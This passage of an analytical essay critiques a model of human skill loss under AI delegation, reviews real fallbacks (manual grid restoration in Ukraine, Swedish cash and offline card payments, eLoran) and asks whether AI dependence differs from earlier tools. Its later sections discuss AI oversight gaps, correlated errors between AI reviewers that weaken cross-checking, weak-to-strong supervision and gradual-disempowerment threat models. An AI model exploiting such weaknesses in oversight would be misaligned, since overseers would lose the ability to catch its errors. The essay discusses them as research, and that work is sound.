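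For any K below one, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose their skill, depending on where they start. The threshold of about 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people whose capability starts at about 0.8 and whose choices and skills vary at random. In the equations, the outcome in which people keep their skill becomes unstable only when K reaches one. In the simulations, average capability ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, but at only 0.16 when K was 0.90. The value of K at which this steep fall occurs depends partly on the starting capability and the amount of random variation that Park and colleagues chose.

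Park and colleagues estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI's test scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 on this measure by March 2023. Calculators already match or beat people at arithmetic, but Park and colleagues consider them safe because they do only a narrow range of tasks. That is reasonable, but neither equation includes the range of tasks, so the equations alone can't explain the difference.

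Park and colleagues recommend reserving 20 per cent of tasks, or one day in a five-day week, for people working without AI. They claim that this would preserve the majority of human capability. In their simulation with K at 0.9, it raises capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which is 92 per cent more than without the policy but less than a third of full capability. People keep more than half only when they reserve 40 per cent of tasks.

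### What the model was fitted to

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from research on students, endoscopists, drivers and pilots. For each group, they calculated the rate from a single figure for lost skill. In the Polish clinics, for example, detection of adenomas fell by 21 per cent in relative terms over 12 weeks, which gives a rate of 0.02 a week. With a fall of 60 per cent, the same formula would have given 0.076 and fitted just as well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom", meaning that the data could not have contradicted them.

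Some of the figures are doubtful too. The students had probably not lost a skill. Park and colleagues treat the pilots' 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability, but a pilot can fail a test after only a slight decline.

Park and colleagues' larger test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. They use internet use in each country as a proxy for delegation, and their model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But countries differ from one another far more than most of them change in 20 years, so a forecast that repeated each country's first score would probably do well too. Internet use also rose alongside many other changes in schools and homes, and the researchers accept that the data can't establish a cause. They reasonably call the threshold a hypothesis, but they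 present it more confidently in their abstract.

### How long relearning would take

The most serious claim is that people could hardly ever recover lost skills. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They calculate that people who start with no skill and stop using AI completely would need about 2,000 units of time (100/α, with α set at 0.05) to reach half of full capability.

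Their own equation gives a very different answer. If people delegate nothing, D is zero, the forgetting term disappears, and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it gives the time needed to get from zero to any capability H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For half capability, H is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51 divided by 0.005, or 102. Its logarithm is about 4.62, and dividing by 1.01 gives 4.58. The time is therefore about 4.6 divided by α, or 92 units when α is 0.05, which is less than a twentieth of the published figure of 2,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, also far below 2,000.

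The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which reflects how slowly people learn at the start. But in this model, people learn faster as they gain skill. They need about 50 units of time to reach a tenth of full capability, another 42 to reach half, and another 43 to reach nine-tenths. Even if ε were 100 times smaller, the time to half capability would only double.

Recovery is no slower than the original loss. With everything delegated and β at 0.03, people would take about 154 units of time to fall from full capability to a hundredth of it, while they could go from zero to nine-tenths of full capability in 135.

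Park and colleagues use a learning rate of 1 when they fit the individual studies, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 for PISA, but none of these rates is tied to a known unit of time. If the PISA rate is per year, reaching half capability would take about 350 years. A rate that slow can't describe how people learn mathematics with teachers, because schools take children from knowing almost no mathematics to sitting the PISA test in about ten years.

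In this model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating. Someone with little skill sees that the AI does better and that everyone around her uses it, so she uses it too and gets no practice. With the simulation's values for γ and δ, delegation declines only when human capability exceeds the AI's by more than the current rate of delegation. If the AI's capability, K, is 0.9 and people still delegate 5 per cent of tasks, their capability has to be above 0.95. A society that relearned a skill halfway and then got its AI back would therefore lose the skill again.

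This is closer to lock-in than to permanent loss, and it calls for a different response. Better textbooks would do little if people had no reason to read them. A rule reserving some work for unaided practice might help, though the 20 per cent figure has little support. If the AI disappeared altogether, nobody could delegate to it, so under the model's assumptions people would start to relearn the technique.

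### Evidence that a loss is permanent

Evidence that a society has permanently lost a skill would have to come from people who tried hard to relearn it, with time, money and no access to the tool that replaced it, and who stopped improving well below the old standard. Several groups would need to fail in this way, since one might have had poor teachers or, like the makers of Fogbank, the wrong ingredients. The lack of a skill doesn't by itself show that it can't be recovered. Hardly anyone in Britain can thatch a roof, but few people have tried to learn.

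Researchers would also have to wait long enough to see whether people recover. In Park and colleagues' model, people who have stopped using AI reach only 1 per cent of full capability after 14 units of time, and someone who ended the study then might conclude that they would never recover. The paper cites the Turkish mathematics experiment as early evidence of lasting harm, but the students in that experiment took their exams straight after practising. Once people had stopped improving without the tool, researchers could give it back. If people had recovered without the tool and declined again after getting it back, the cause would be continued delegation. If they had never recovered without it, the loss would be more lasting than the equation allows.

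People also have to know the old standard. Verhoeven and Pendray could compare their steel with blades in museums, but nobody can watch a Stone Age toolmaker at work. Researchers who expect a skill to decline can record how well people do it now and film experts at work before the last of them retire. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes efforts to preserve its records and change how it teaches weapons work to new staff, which would protect both written and unwritten knowledge.

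People who want nuclear disarmament to last are trying to prevent a technique from being recovered, and their plans give some idea of how much would have to disappear. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a country would have to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about the weapons, and let tacit knowledge fade. A country that lost its experts but kept its factories and training colleges would find recovery much easier.

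A society can also find another way to do what a technique did without recovering the technique itself. If the NNSA had never managed to make Fogbank again, it might have used the substitute, and the old recipe would have mattered mainly to historians. But even a successful recovery can come too late. If engineers needed 92 weeks to relearn how to run a waterworks by hand, they would eventually regain the skill, but the town would run out of water within days.

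## Whether fallbacks work when they are needed

The town that can't run its waterworks by hand needs help within days, from people who already know what to do. Losing the main system is the surest way to find out whether a fallback is fictional, in Shelby's sense. Electricity, payments and satellite navigation have all been lost, at least briefly.

### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders began cutting off power supplied by three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had got into the companies' networks months earlier through emails with infected Word and Excel attachments, then stolen passwords and studied the control systems. Now they used those systems to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect or cut off a line, at about 30 substations. Some 225,000 customers lost power. Kessler points out in *Lessons Learned from the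 Power Outage in Ukraine* that this figure counts homes and other buildings, so the number of people without power was larger.

The intruders also tried to stop the companies from recovering. The US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. They said the attackers erased files on control computers, corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduled the computers' backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls also jammed one company's call centre. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia.

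With their screens useless, the companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by an American cybersecurity training institute, reports that the companies restored all service within three to six hours. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, had restored power to 80,000 customers by 6:56 that evening.

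The companies took much longer to recover their control systems than to restore the power. When the American investigators published their account two months later, all three were still running in a limited state. For customers, the outage was a fairly ordinary winter power cut. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers.

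The crews had advantages they might not have next time. The breakers and lines were undamaged, and the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. A second attack in December 2016 was more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024), operators again had to close breakers by hand, this time without a full view of the system. The attackers had also tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment before an electrical fault can damage it. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, concluded that the attackers wanted the crews to damage unprotected equipment by restoring power to it. The plan failed because of programming errors, but it shows that attackers who know about a fallback can try to make its use cause further damage.

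From October 2022 Russia attacked the grid mainly with missiles and drones. Manual switching is much less useful against these, because operators can't close a breaker that has been destroyed. Strikes damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory, and the average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks between 10 October and the end of the year. Ukraine needed spare transformers and other equipment, some of which it had stockpiled before the invasion. The Congressional Research Service lists skilled manual control as one of several reasons why cyberattacks did so little lasting damage, along with foreign help, Russian mistakes and some luck.

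### Doubts about American utilities

SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation than Ukraine's might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources noted in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), its report on the bill of that name, that Ukraine ran its grid by hand more than most American utilities did.

One worry is whether utilities have enough staff to run a fallback. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Analysis of the U.S. Electric Sector* (2016) explains that utilities had been adopting automation since the early twentieth century, partly to keep up with demand and partly to employ fewer people. E&E News, an energy news service, described "Fred", an old-time utility worker who slept at the substation and changed settings whenever someone asked him to. Three security experts suggested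 that the most important parts of the grid might again need workers like him.

Manual control is also harder across several states than in one small region, according to Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial cyberattacks when he spoke to E&E News. If ten crews each need an hour to reach a substation and close its breakers, they can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours. By then, the batteries that run the radios and switching equipment may be flat.

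There was also evidence that the doubters were too pessimistic. Losing the control computers doesn't by itself cause an outage, because electricity keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. SANS analysts had seen many such systems fail without an outage. In 2017 the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets the grid's reliability standards (NERC) examined how a group of utilities would recover from a blackout without these computers. They concluded that every participant could still carry out its restoration plan, though more slowly, especially in the later stages and in work that needed a lot of coordination (FERC and NERC 2017).

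This is the best American evidence on the question, and it is encouraging. But the study team judged plans and preparations, and did so without a hostile power disrupting the telephones. Some of the utilities had planned specifically for the loss of their computers, while others relied on their general readiness for emergencies. The second group may well have been right that their staff could cope, but they had less evidence for it.

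Critics of the idea included Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, who told E&E News that it made more sense to write secure software and patch it than to spend effort on old equipment. Tom Fanning, who ran the large utility Southern Company, took the other side, saying the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it". Although the industry did once run the grid that way, an engineer hired in 2010 may never have done so.

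### What became of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

A group of senators including Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho first introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016 to study how older technology could protect the newest. *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2019), from Risch's office, described the aim as replacing automated systems with "low-tech redundancies, like manual procedures controlled by human operators". A hacker overseas would then need someone with physical access to the equipment.

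The bill itself was more modest. It authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteers from the energy industry, and $1.5 million for a working group and reports to Congress. It gave no agency new power to regulate. The version the Senate passed in June 2019 still included tests of "analog and nondigital control systems", according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

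Congress enacted the measure that December as part of a defence bill, but by then its sponsors were describing it differently. *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019) referred to replacing networked systems with "less complex connections" and dropped the earlier mention of manual procedures. The two aims overlap, since a simpler connection gives an attacker fewer ways in, but only manual procedures would have required utilities to consider who would drive to the equipment and operate it.

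A Department of Energy task force, whose results appear on Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* page, produced a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, a model design for utilities' control networks, and a list of 20 kinds of weakness in industrial control systems. It also wrote a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which the department published in June 2022. Engineers using this approach imagine the worst thing an intruder could do, then design the equipment to prevent it or reduce the harm. For example, they might install a mechanical valve that opens at a safe pressure whatever the computer commands.

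The strategy may prevent more damage than even a large number of workers operating equipment by hand, and the department has since worked with two national laboratories to put it into practice. But none of the products on the laboratory's list tests whether a utility can restore power by hand. The law was inspired by a manual fallback that had worked in Ukraine, but it has led mainly to advice on designing systems that would need that fallback less.

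### Sweden returns to cash

Swedes gave up cash because cards and phones were more convenient. In surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from 39 per cent in 2010 to 9 per cent in 2020. Swish, a phone payment service that the large banks launched in 2012, took over even small payments between friends. Shops could refuse cash by putting up a notice, and many did. Each person who stopped using cash gave shops and banks another reason to stop handling it.

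The full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine changed the Riksbank's priorities. Its *Payments Report 2026*, published in March, advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor (about £80) in cash for each adult, in mixed denominations. That is roughly what an adult spends on food in a week, plus a little extra. Someone who could earn 2 per cent interest on the money gives up 20 kronor a year. The report also recommended having cards from both Visa and Mastercard, a phone payment service, and physical cards whose PINs people remember.

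About eight in ten Swedes told the Riksbank that they had some cash at home. But banknotes are useful only if a shop will take them, has change, and employs someone who can recognise a forgery. The Riksbank therefore asks people to pay with cash regularly, so that everyone stays in practice. The car town ran one bus route at a loss for the same reason.

Rules on accepting cash matter for the same reason. A Swedish government inquiry proposed in December 2024 that some public bodies and businesses be required to accept it, and the Riksbank supported the idea. Norway had strengthened customers' right to pay in cash two months earlier. The Riksbank also wants a ceiling of 10,000 kronor on cash purchases in shops, to make money laundering harder. The two policies are compatible, because the ceiling is ten times the emergency reserve and larger purchases, such as cars, can wait until a power cut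 ends.

In a survey in the same report, small businesses named cash and Swish as their most common fallbacks if their internet connection failed, but Swish needs an internet connection too. A shop that loses only its own broadband can still use Swish over the mobile network. If the whole area is offline, Swish won't work, and a shop relying on it may not find out until customers are waiting to pay.

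### How offline card payments work

Since 1 July 2026, Swedes have also been able to buy more essential goods by card when the network is down. Normally a shop's card terminal contacts the customer's bank, which checks that the card is valid and the account has enough money. In an offline payment, the terminal must accept or refuse the payment without contacting the bank. The card's chip usually checks the PIN and uses a digital signature to prove that the card is genuine. The terminal stores a record of the purchase and sends it to the bank when the connection returns.

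An offline card terminal can't check whether the account is empty, so a customer could spend the same 500 kronor in five shops. Banks can limit this by programming the chip to count offline purchases and refuse more after a set number or amount. Suppose a supermarket makes 2,000 offline sales averaging 300 kronor. If one customer in a hundred can't pay, someone loses 6,000 kronor, but people have been able to take home 600,000 kronor worth of food.

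Who loses the 6,000 depends on the contracts. Under ordinary card rules, the bank that issued the card generally bears the loss if its chip approved the purchase. A shop that stores sales and requests approval later may have to bear the loss if the bank refuses. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), which announced the Swedish scheme, gives no spending limit and no rule for sharing losses. A shop manager would want to know both before deciding whether to keep serving customers.

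The scheme covers food, medicines and fuel from staffed petrol stations. It works with most Visa and Mastercard cards from seven participating groups of banks, but cardholders must be at least 18 and have the physical card and its PIN. Anyone under 18 would still need cash, as would someone who pays for everything by phone and has forgotten her PIN. The terminal and the till also need electricity. The Riksbank is studying an offline version of Swish that would help people without cards, though it would not help shops that have lost power.

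The launch followed months of technical work by banks, card networks and shops, but the announcement reports no trial with the network switched off. In 2025 the Riksbank also reviewed the crisis preparations of twelve important payment companies and judged them sufficient. The review relied on information collected from the companies and covered only peacetime crises. It is better evidence that the companies have prepared than that a shop could complete a sale during an outage.

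In July 2021 a ransomware attack reached the tills of the Swedish grocery chain Coop through software supplied by an American company, and Coop closed most of its roughly 800 stores. Cash didn't help, and offline card payments wouldn't have either, because the staff couldn't ring up the goods. Some stores reopened by having customers scan and pay with a phone app, so in this case the newest way of paying was the fallback. To stay open during this kind of failure, shops need price lists and a way to record sales on paper, and probably an agreement about which goods they will sell.

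### Navigation and timing without satellites

The US Naval Academy dropped its main course in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, as GPS made the skill seem unnecessary. It brought back brief lessons in 2015 because the Navy was worried that an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, gave navigation by the stars as an example of a skill people can lose without harm.

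A navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. With an almanac, the navigator can then draw a line on the chart that the ship must be on. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. The method needs a clear sky, a visible horizon and a good clock. At the equator, a clock that is four seconds wrong can shift the calculated position by a nautical mile, so a navigator whose only accurate clock takes its time from GPS doesn't have a fallback that is independent of GPS.

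A skilled navigator can usually find the ship's position to within a mile or two, which is good enough in mid-ocean but not for entering a harbour in fog. A few lessons at the academy also won't keep an officer skilled for 20 years. The pilots in Casner's simulator had learned the old methods thoroughly, but most of them still lost track of where they were.

Phone networks, power grids and broadcasters also use satellite signals to keep distant equipment in step, often to within a few millionths of a second, which a sextant can't do. In January 2016 the US Air Force retired an old GPS satellite and accidentally caused others to broadcast a time that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second. The error disrupted some of the BBC's digital radio broadcasts and set off alarms at telephone companies, though GPS receivers still gave the right position.

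Official estimates of the cost of a long failure are large but rough. A study published by the British government in 2023 estimated that losing all satellite navigation for seven days would cost £7.6 billion. A 2019 study for the US government put the cost of losing GPS at about $1 billion a day, and more during planting season. That makes the daily loss higher in Britain than in the United States, whose economy is several times larger. Both estimates are unlikely to be right unless Britain is much worse prepared. The studies used different methods and counted different industries, so their estimates are more useful for deciding whether a backup costing millions is worth considering than for choosing between two such backups.

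The rival satellite systems described earlier protect users if one government switches its own off, but they give much less protection against jamming, because they all send very weak signals from thousands of miles away on similar frequencies. The backup that has attracted most interest is eLoran, an improved version of a radio system from the Second World War. Powerful transmitters on the ground send out precisely timed low-frequency pulses, and a receiver calculates its position from the differences in their arrival times. In a trial off Yorkshire in 2008, the authorities that run Britain's lighthouses jammed GPS around one of their ships. Several of its instruments failed, and some displayed false positions, but its eLoran receiver kept working.

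Britain then ran an eLoran service for ships in the Strait of Dover and along its east coast, but closed it at the end of 2015 because Norway and France were shutting down transmitters the service also needed. Its transmitter at Anthorn in Cumbria kept running to provide time signals, but ships can't navigate by it alone because they need signals from at least three transmitters to find their position. In November 2025 the government announced £71 million for a new national eLoran programme. If the new system prevented a tenth of the loss from a seven-day failure, it would save £760 million. It would then be worth building for £71 million if the chance of such a failure during its life were above about one in 11. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the system and of persuading shipowners and phone companies to buy receivers.

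The United States closed its own older Loran network in 2010. A 2018 law required the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years if Congress funded it, but Congress didn't.

Flights around the Baltic have mostly continued despite frequent GPS jamming, because most large airports have radio beacons on the ground that can guide aircraft in without satellites. The approach to Tartu in Estonia relied on GPS, however, and in April 2024 Finnair suspended its flights there for about a month after interference forced two aircraft to turn back. Flights resumed once the airport had introduced an approach that did not rely on GPS.

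### Cost, practice, independence and speed

Some of these fallbacks are cheap but limited, and others would do much more if anyone finished building them.

| Fallback | Cost | Practice | What it still needs | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing breakers by hand | Crews and manual controls | Real attacks in Ukraine; mostly plans and exercises in the US | Undamaged equipment, roads, a way to communicate | 3 to 6 hours in 2015 |
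| Cash | About 1,000 kronor per adult, plus the upkeep of cash services | Little, unless people use it regularly | Willing shops, change, working tills or paper records | Minutes |
| Offline cards | Technical changes and some unpaid bills | Little for customers, who already know how to use a card | Power, physical cards, remembered PINs | Minutes, if terminals are ready |
| Navigation by the stars | Sextants, almanacs and training | Regular sightings at sea | Clear sky and an accurate clock | Usually by the next clear dawn or dusk |
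| eLoran | £71 million announced in Britain | Almost none, if receivers run all the time | At least three transmitters for position, and a receiver | Seconds, once built |

Manual operation may be the most expensive item in the table, although the table gives no price for it. Ukraine inherited its manual controls, and its companies already employed the crews. A utility that has removed both would have to pay every year for people it rarely needs. It could reduce the cost by giving them ordinary maintenance work, which would also keep them familiar with the substations.

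How quickly a fallback must start depends on how long people can wait. Most households can tolerate six hours without electricity, but a patient on a ventilator needs a battery that takes over at once and a generator that starts before the battery runs out. A household with 1,000 kronor in cash can buy food for about a week while the payment system is repaired. A fallback that starts quickly can therefore be small if it lasts until a slower one is ready.

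Independence is harder to judge, because the connections between systems tend to show up only when something breaks. British ships lost a backup when two other countries closed their transmitters, and cash was no use to Coop's shoppers. *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper on Microsoft's dominance, argued that computers running the same software could all fail together. In ASIS International's *Power Play*, which discusses the paper, Marcus Sachs, then chief security officer at NERC, applies this to electricity. He thought Ukraine's standardised Soviet grid made it easier to attack, and that an intruder who broke into one American utility would find the next one run differently. So the Soviet-era grid that gave the crews their manual controls may also have helped the attackers.

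Failures can also coincide without any known connection. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) describes outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In the same period, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Even if the outages were unrelated, a traveller could have lost her flight and access to her bank at the same time. The aviation authorities could safely keep aircraft on the ground, but a power company can't protect its customers by stopping service.

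### What a convincing drill would involve

A utility can test much of its manual fallback without cutting anyone off. Power keeps flowing when the control computers are off, so the utility could disconnect the computers in one district for a day and have crews run the substations by telephone and radio. It could make the test harder by taking away the telephones too. A national exercise in 2021 showed that many organisations had no second or third way to communicate, a gap that is easy to miss in a written plan. Crews could practise restoring a dead line during planned maintenance, when the line is off anyway.

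American exercises are often easier than this. Every two years since 2011, NERC has run GridEx, a large exercise in which utilities respond to a simulated attack by hackers and saboteurs. But the Congressional Research Service notes that exercises and models often begin with everything working, including communications, whereas Ukraine has had to run a grid that was already damaged. A useful drill might start on the third day of a crisis, with a fifth of the staff missing and half the spare parts gone.

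Sweden could test its payment fallbacks by disconnecting the card terminals in one town for an afternoon and counting how many people manage to buy food. The organisers should include someone without a phone, someone who has forgotten her PIN, and a 16-year-old. A week later they could add up the purchases that were still unpaid and see who bore the loss. Shops should learn the date only at the last minute, because a manager who knows it in advance will order extra change.

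Tests of timing backups have to last much longer, until a clock running on its own would no longer be accurate enough. A good clock in a telephone exchange can stay accurate enough for hours or days after it loses the satellite signal, so an exchange with no other source of time would easily pass a one-hour test. Similarly, a generator test that ends before the first refuelling would not reveal that the fuel supplier needs electricity to run its pumps.

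Whoever runs a drill should decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as restoring power to less than 80 per cent of customers within six hours. Otherwise almost any result can be called a success. One good result is also weak evidence. Even if a fallback works in ten out of ten independent drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thirty successes in a row would lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

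Few organisations will run 30 full drills, but most have many small failures they could treat as drills. Each time a shop's broadband goes down or a substation loses contact with its control room, someone could record which fallback people tried, how long it took and what was missing. When Tartu airport's approach procedure failed, nobody was hurt, and the airport had a better procedure a month later.

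## Whether the record of earlier tools carries over to artificial intelligence

Tartu airport recovered from the jamming because people still knew how to bring aircraft in without satellites. With earlier tools, somebody has generally kept that kind of knowledge. Numerals, farming and electricity made nearly everyone dependent and left most people far better off, and the warning in the *Phaedrus* left out most of what writing would make possible. These results support the conclusion that dependence on AI will benefit people too, but only if whatever made the earlier results good still applies.

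*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" technologies even though they changed the world. It rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a rival view, common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and the resulting systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades to change how people lived.

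The speed at which a technology spreads matters because a society with decades to adjust has more chance to notice what it is losing. But AI might differ from earlier tools even if it spread slowly.

### Wants without means

Green accepts dependence on fire and electricity but calls dependence on AI for intelligence "another thing entirely". He argues that when one person hands a job to another, somebody still knows how to do it and can explain it, whereas perhaps nobody does when people hand it to an AI system. People still choose goals, such as reaching a town or learning a subject, but they lose any ability to achieve them on their own.

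Green compares this with a reading of the philosopher Hegel in which a master who relies on a slave for all his work is in a sense enslaved too, because he can achieve nothing without the slave. Green thinks people who rely on AI for everything could become "enslaved masters".

Most people already rely largely on things they don't understand. Adam Smith's labourer could not have made his own coat, but the weavers and dyers understood their parts of the work. In the world Green imagines, only a few "architects" direct the AI systems, each in a single field. His argument is therefore much stronger if understanding disappears from society as a whole than if it only becomes more specialised.

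He adds that AI can change what people want, through recommendations and nudges. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a concert, and a year later asks it what she would enjoy. She may be happier with its choices than with her own. But unlike an electric cooker, the assistant gives her advice, so the company that runs it now has some influence over her aims as well as her means. Advertisers have long sought this kind of influence, but it would be new for it to come from the same tool she uses to think about whether she wants something.

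### Institutions that no longer need people

A second argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which holds that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a set of beliefs that destroyed its believers would tend to die out with them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after anyone, even if no AI system disobeys or seeks power.

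On this account, earlier machines did no such damage because they made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. Workers' share of American national output stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, including during electrification and the first decades of computing. Someone using a calculator still had to decide which sum to do, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can increasingly make that kind of decision too.

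Rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens, illustrate what might change. Suppose a government collects £80 billion a year by taxing wages, and a protest stops a tenth of the year's work. The government loses £8 billion. If AI companies later supply most of its revenue and wage taxes only £10 billion, the same protest costs it £1 billion. Elections may continue as before, but the government can more easily afford to ignore the protesters.

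Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would prevent poverty, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Pettit worried about this sort of unchecked power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer while losing influence. In their worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

They also expect the decline to begin before AI can do the work. A student who thinks AI will soon translate as well as she could has less reason to study languages, and a firm has less reason to train her. Even people who can see the danger may go along with it, because a company that keeps humans in every decision could lose customers to one that doesn't.

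The evidence from oil states is not clear enough to establish the argument. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian, though others think it has had that effect since the 1970s. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. Pensioners vote, which suggests that voting itself gives people some protection. It is hard to say how much, since every country that has held elections has also needed its people to work.

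Some critics also reply that AI could defend people's influence as well as weaken it. If everyone had a system that faithfully served them, those systems could follow legislation, negotiate, and warn their users when they were losing power. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their possible remedies. But loyal advisers can still give advice that harms the group as a whole. For example, excellent advisers to two rival countries might each tell their own side that it must automate its army because the other will. Nobody knows whether more capable advisers would help rivals reach an agreement or only help them evade one.

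Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is close to the view that dependence is acceptable while there is a way back. Like a way back, these protections help only people who can tell when the machine is wrong.

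### A tool that does the checking too

People can usually check a narrow tool with some other skill, as when a rough estimate shows that a calculator's answer is wrong. A general tool could take over the sum, the estimate and the decision about whether to worry. It could also write the software that tests it and help design its replacement. People would then depend on the tool for two ordinary protections against a bad dependence, noticing the fault and building a substitute.

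*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in AI research. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. AI increases the need for oversight by producing more work, faster. It may also make people less able to provide it, because researchers who stop writing code and running experiments could lose the detailed knowledge they use to find errors. The earlier experiments on pilots and students give some reason to expect this loss.

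AI could equally narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that it can give researchers more time for checking, and that AI systems leave detailed records of their work. These systems can be watched continuously, which human employees would find unacceptable, and one system can review another's work.

That last protection is weaker if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in ten. About 10 errors in every 1,000 get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 100 do if the reviewers are copies of one model and miss exactly the same errors.

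Programming offers an encouraging precedent. Programmers once wrote instructions in something close to the machine's own code. Most now write in languages closer to English, and a program called a compiler translates them. Few programmers could check the translation by hand, but Chan and colleagues point out that these languages let programmers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Programmers even use compilers to build new compilers, so there is precedent for a tool that helps to make its own successor. But people design the rules a compiler follows and can inspect them, whereas an AI model acquires the rules by which it reaches an answer in training, without anyone writing them out.

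AI has also begun to work on supervising AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The experiment suggests that AI can help people check AI, but also that people may come to rely on AI for the methods of checking.

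### The case for continuity

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They would reform the trials, because they object both to treating existing professions and rules as fixed and to assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

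If Kapoor and colleagues are right, societies will have time to find out which dependencies are going badly. They regard institutions as a source of stability, though one in need of serious reform, and want much more effort to go into resilience. Their optimism about AI depends on people doing this work. Electricity likewise became safe to depend on partly because people wrote wiring codes, trained electricians and built standby generators.

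Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that people should not confuse handing over tasks with automating a whole process. People can give AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects them to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His example is software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear that users are better off.

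He thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, since their involvement gives them opportunities to keep control. He makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build its successors without human involvement. He says this could upset the balance, and he would rather regulate it than limit computing power.

Narayanan and Kulveit agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both think people are safer while important work needs them, but they disagree about whether that will last. Narayanan expects hard-to-specify work to remain for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove it, because waiting for a person takes time and money, which gives every firm a reason to eliminate the bottleneck that protects people.

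Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that this limit won't be easy to remove. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Narayanan himself puts little weight on such limits, because AI may overcome them soon.

### How far delegation has gone

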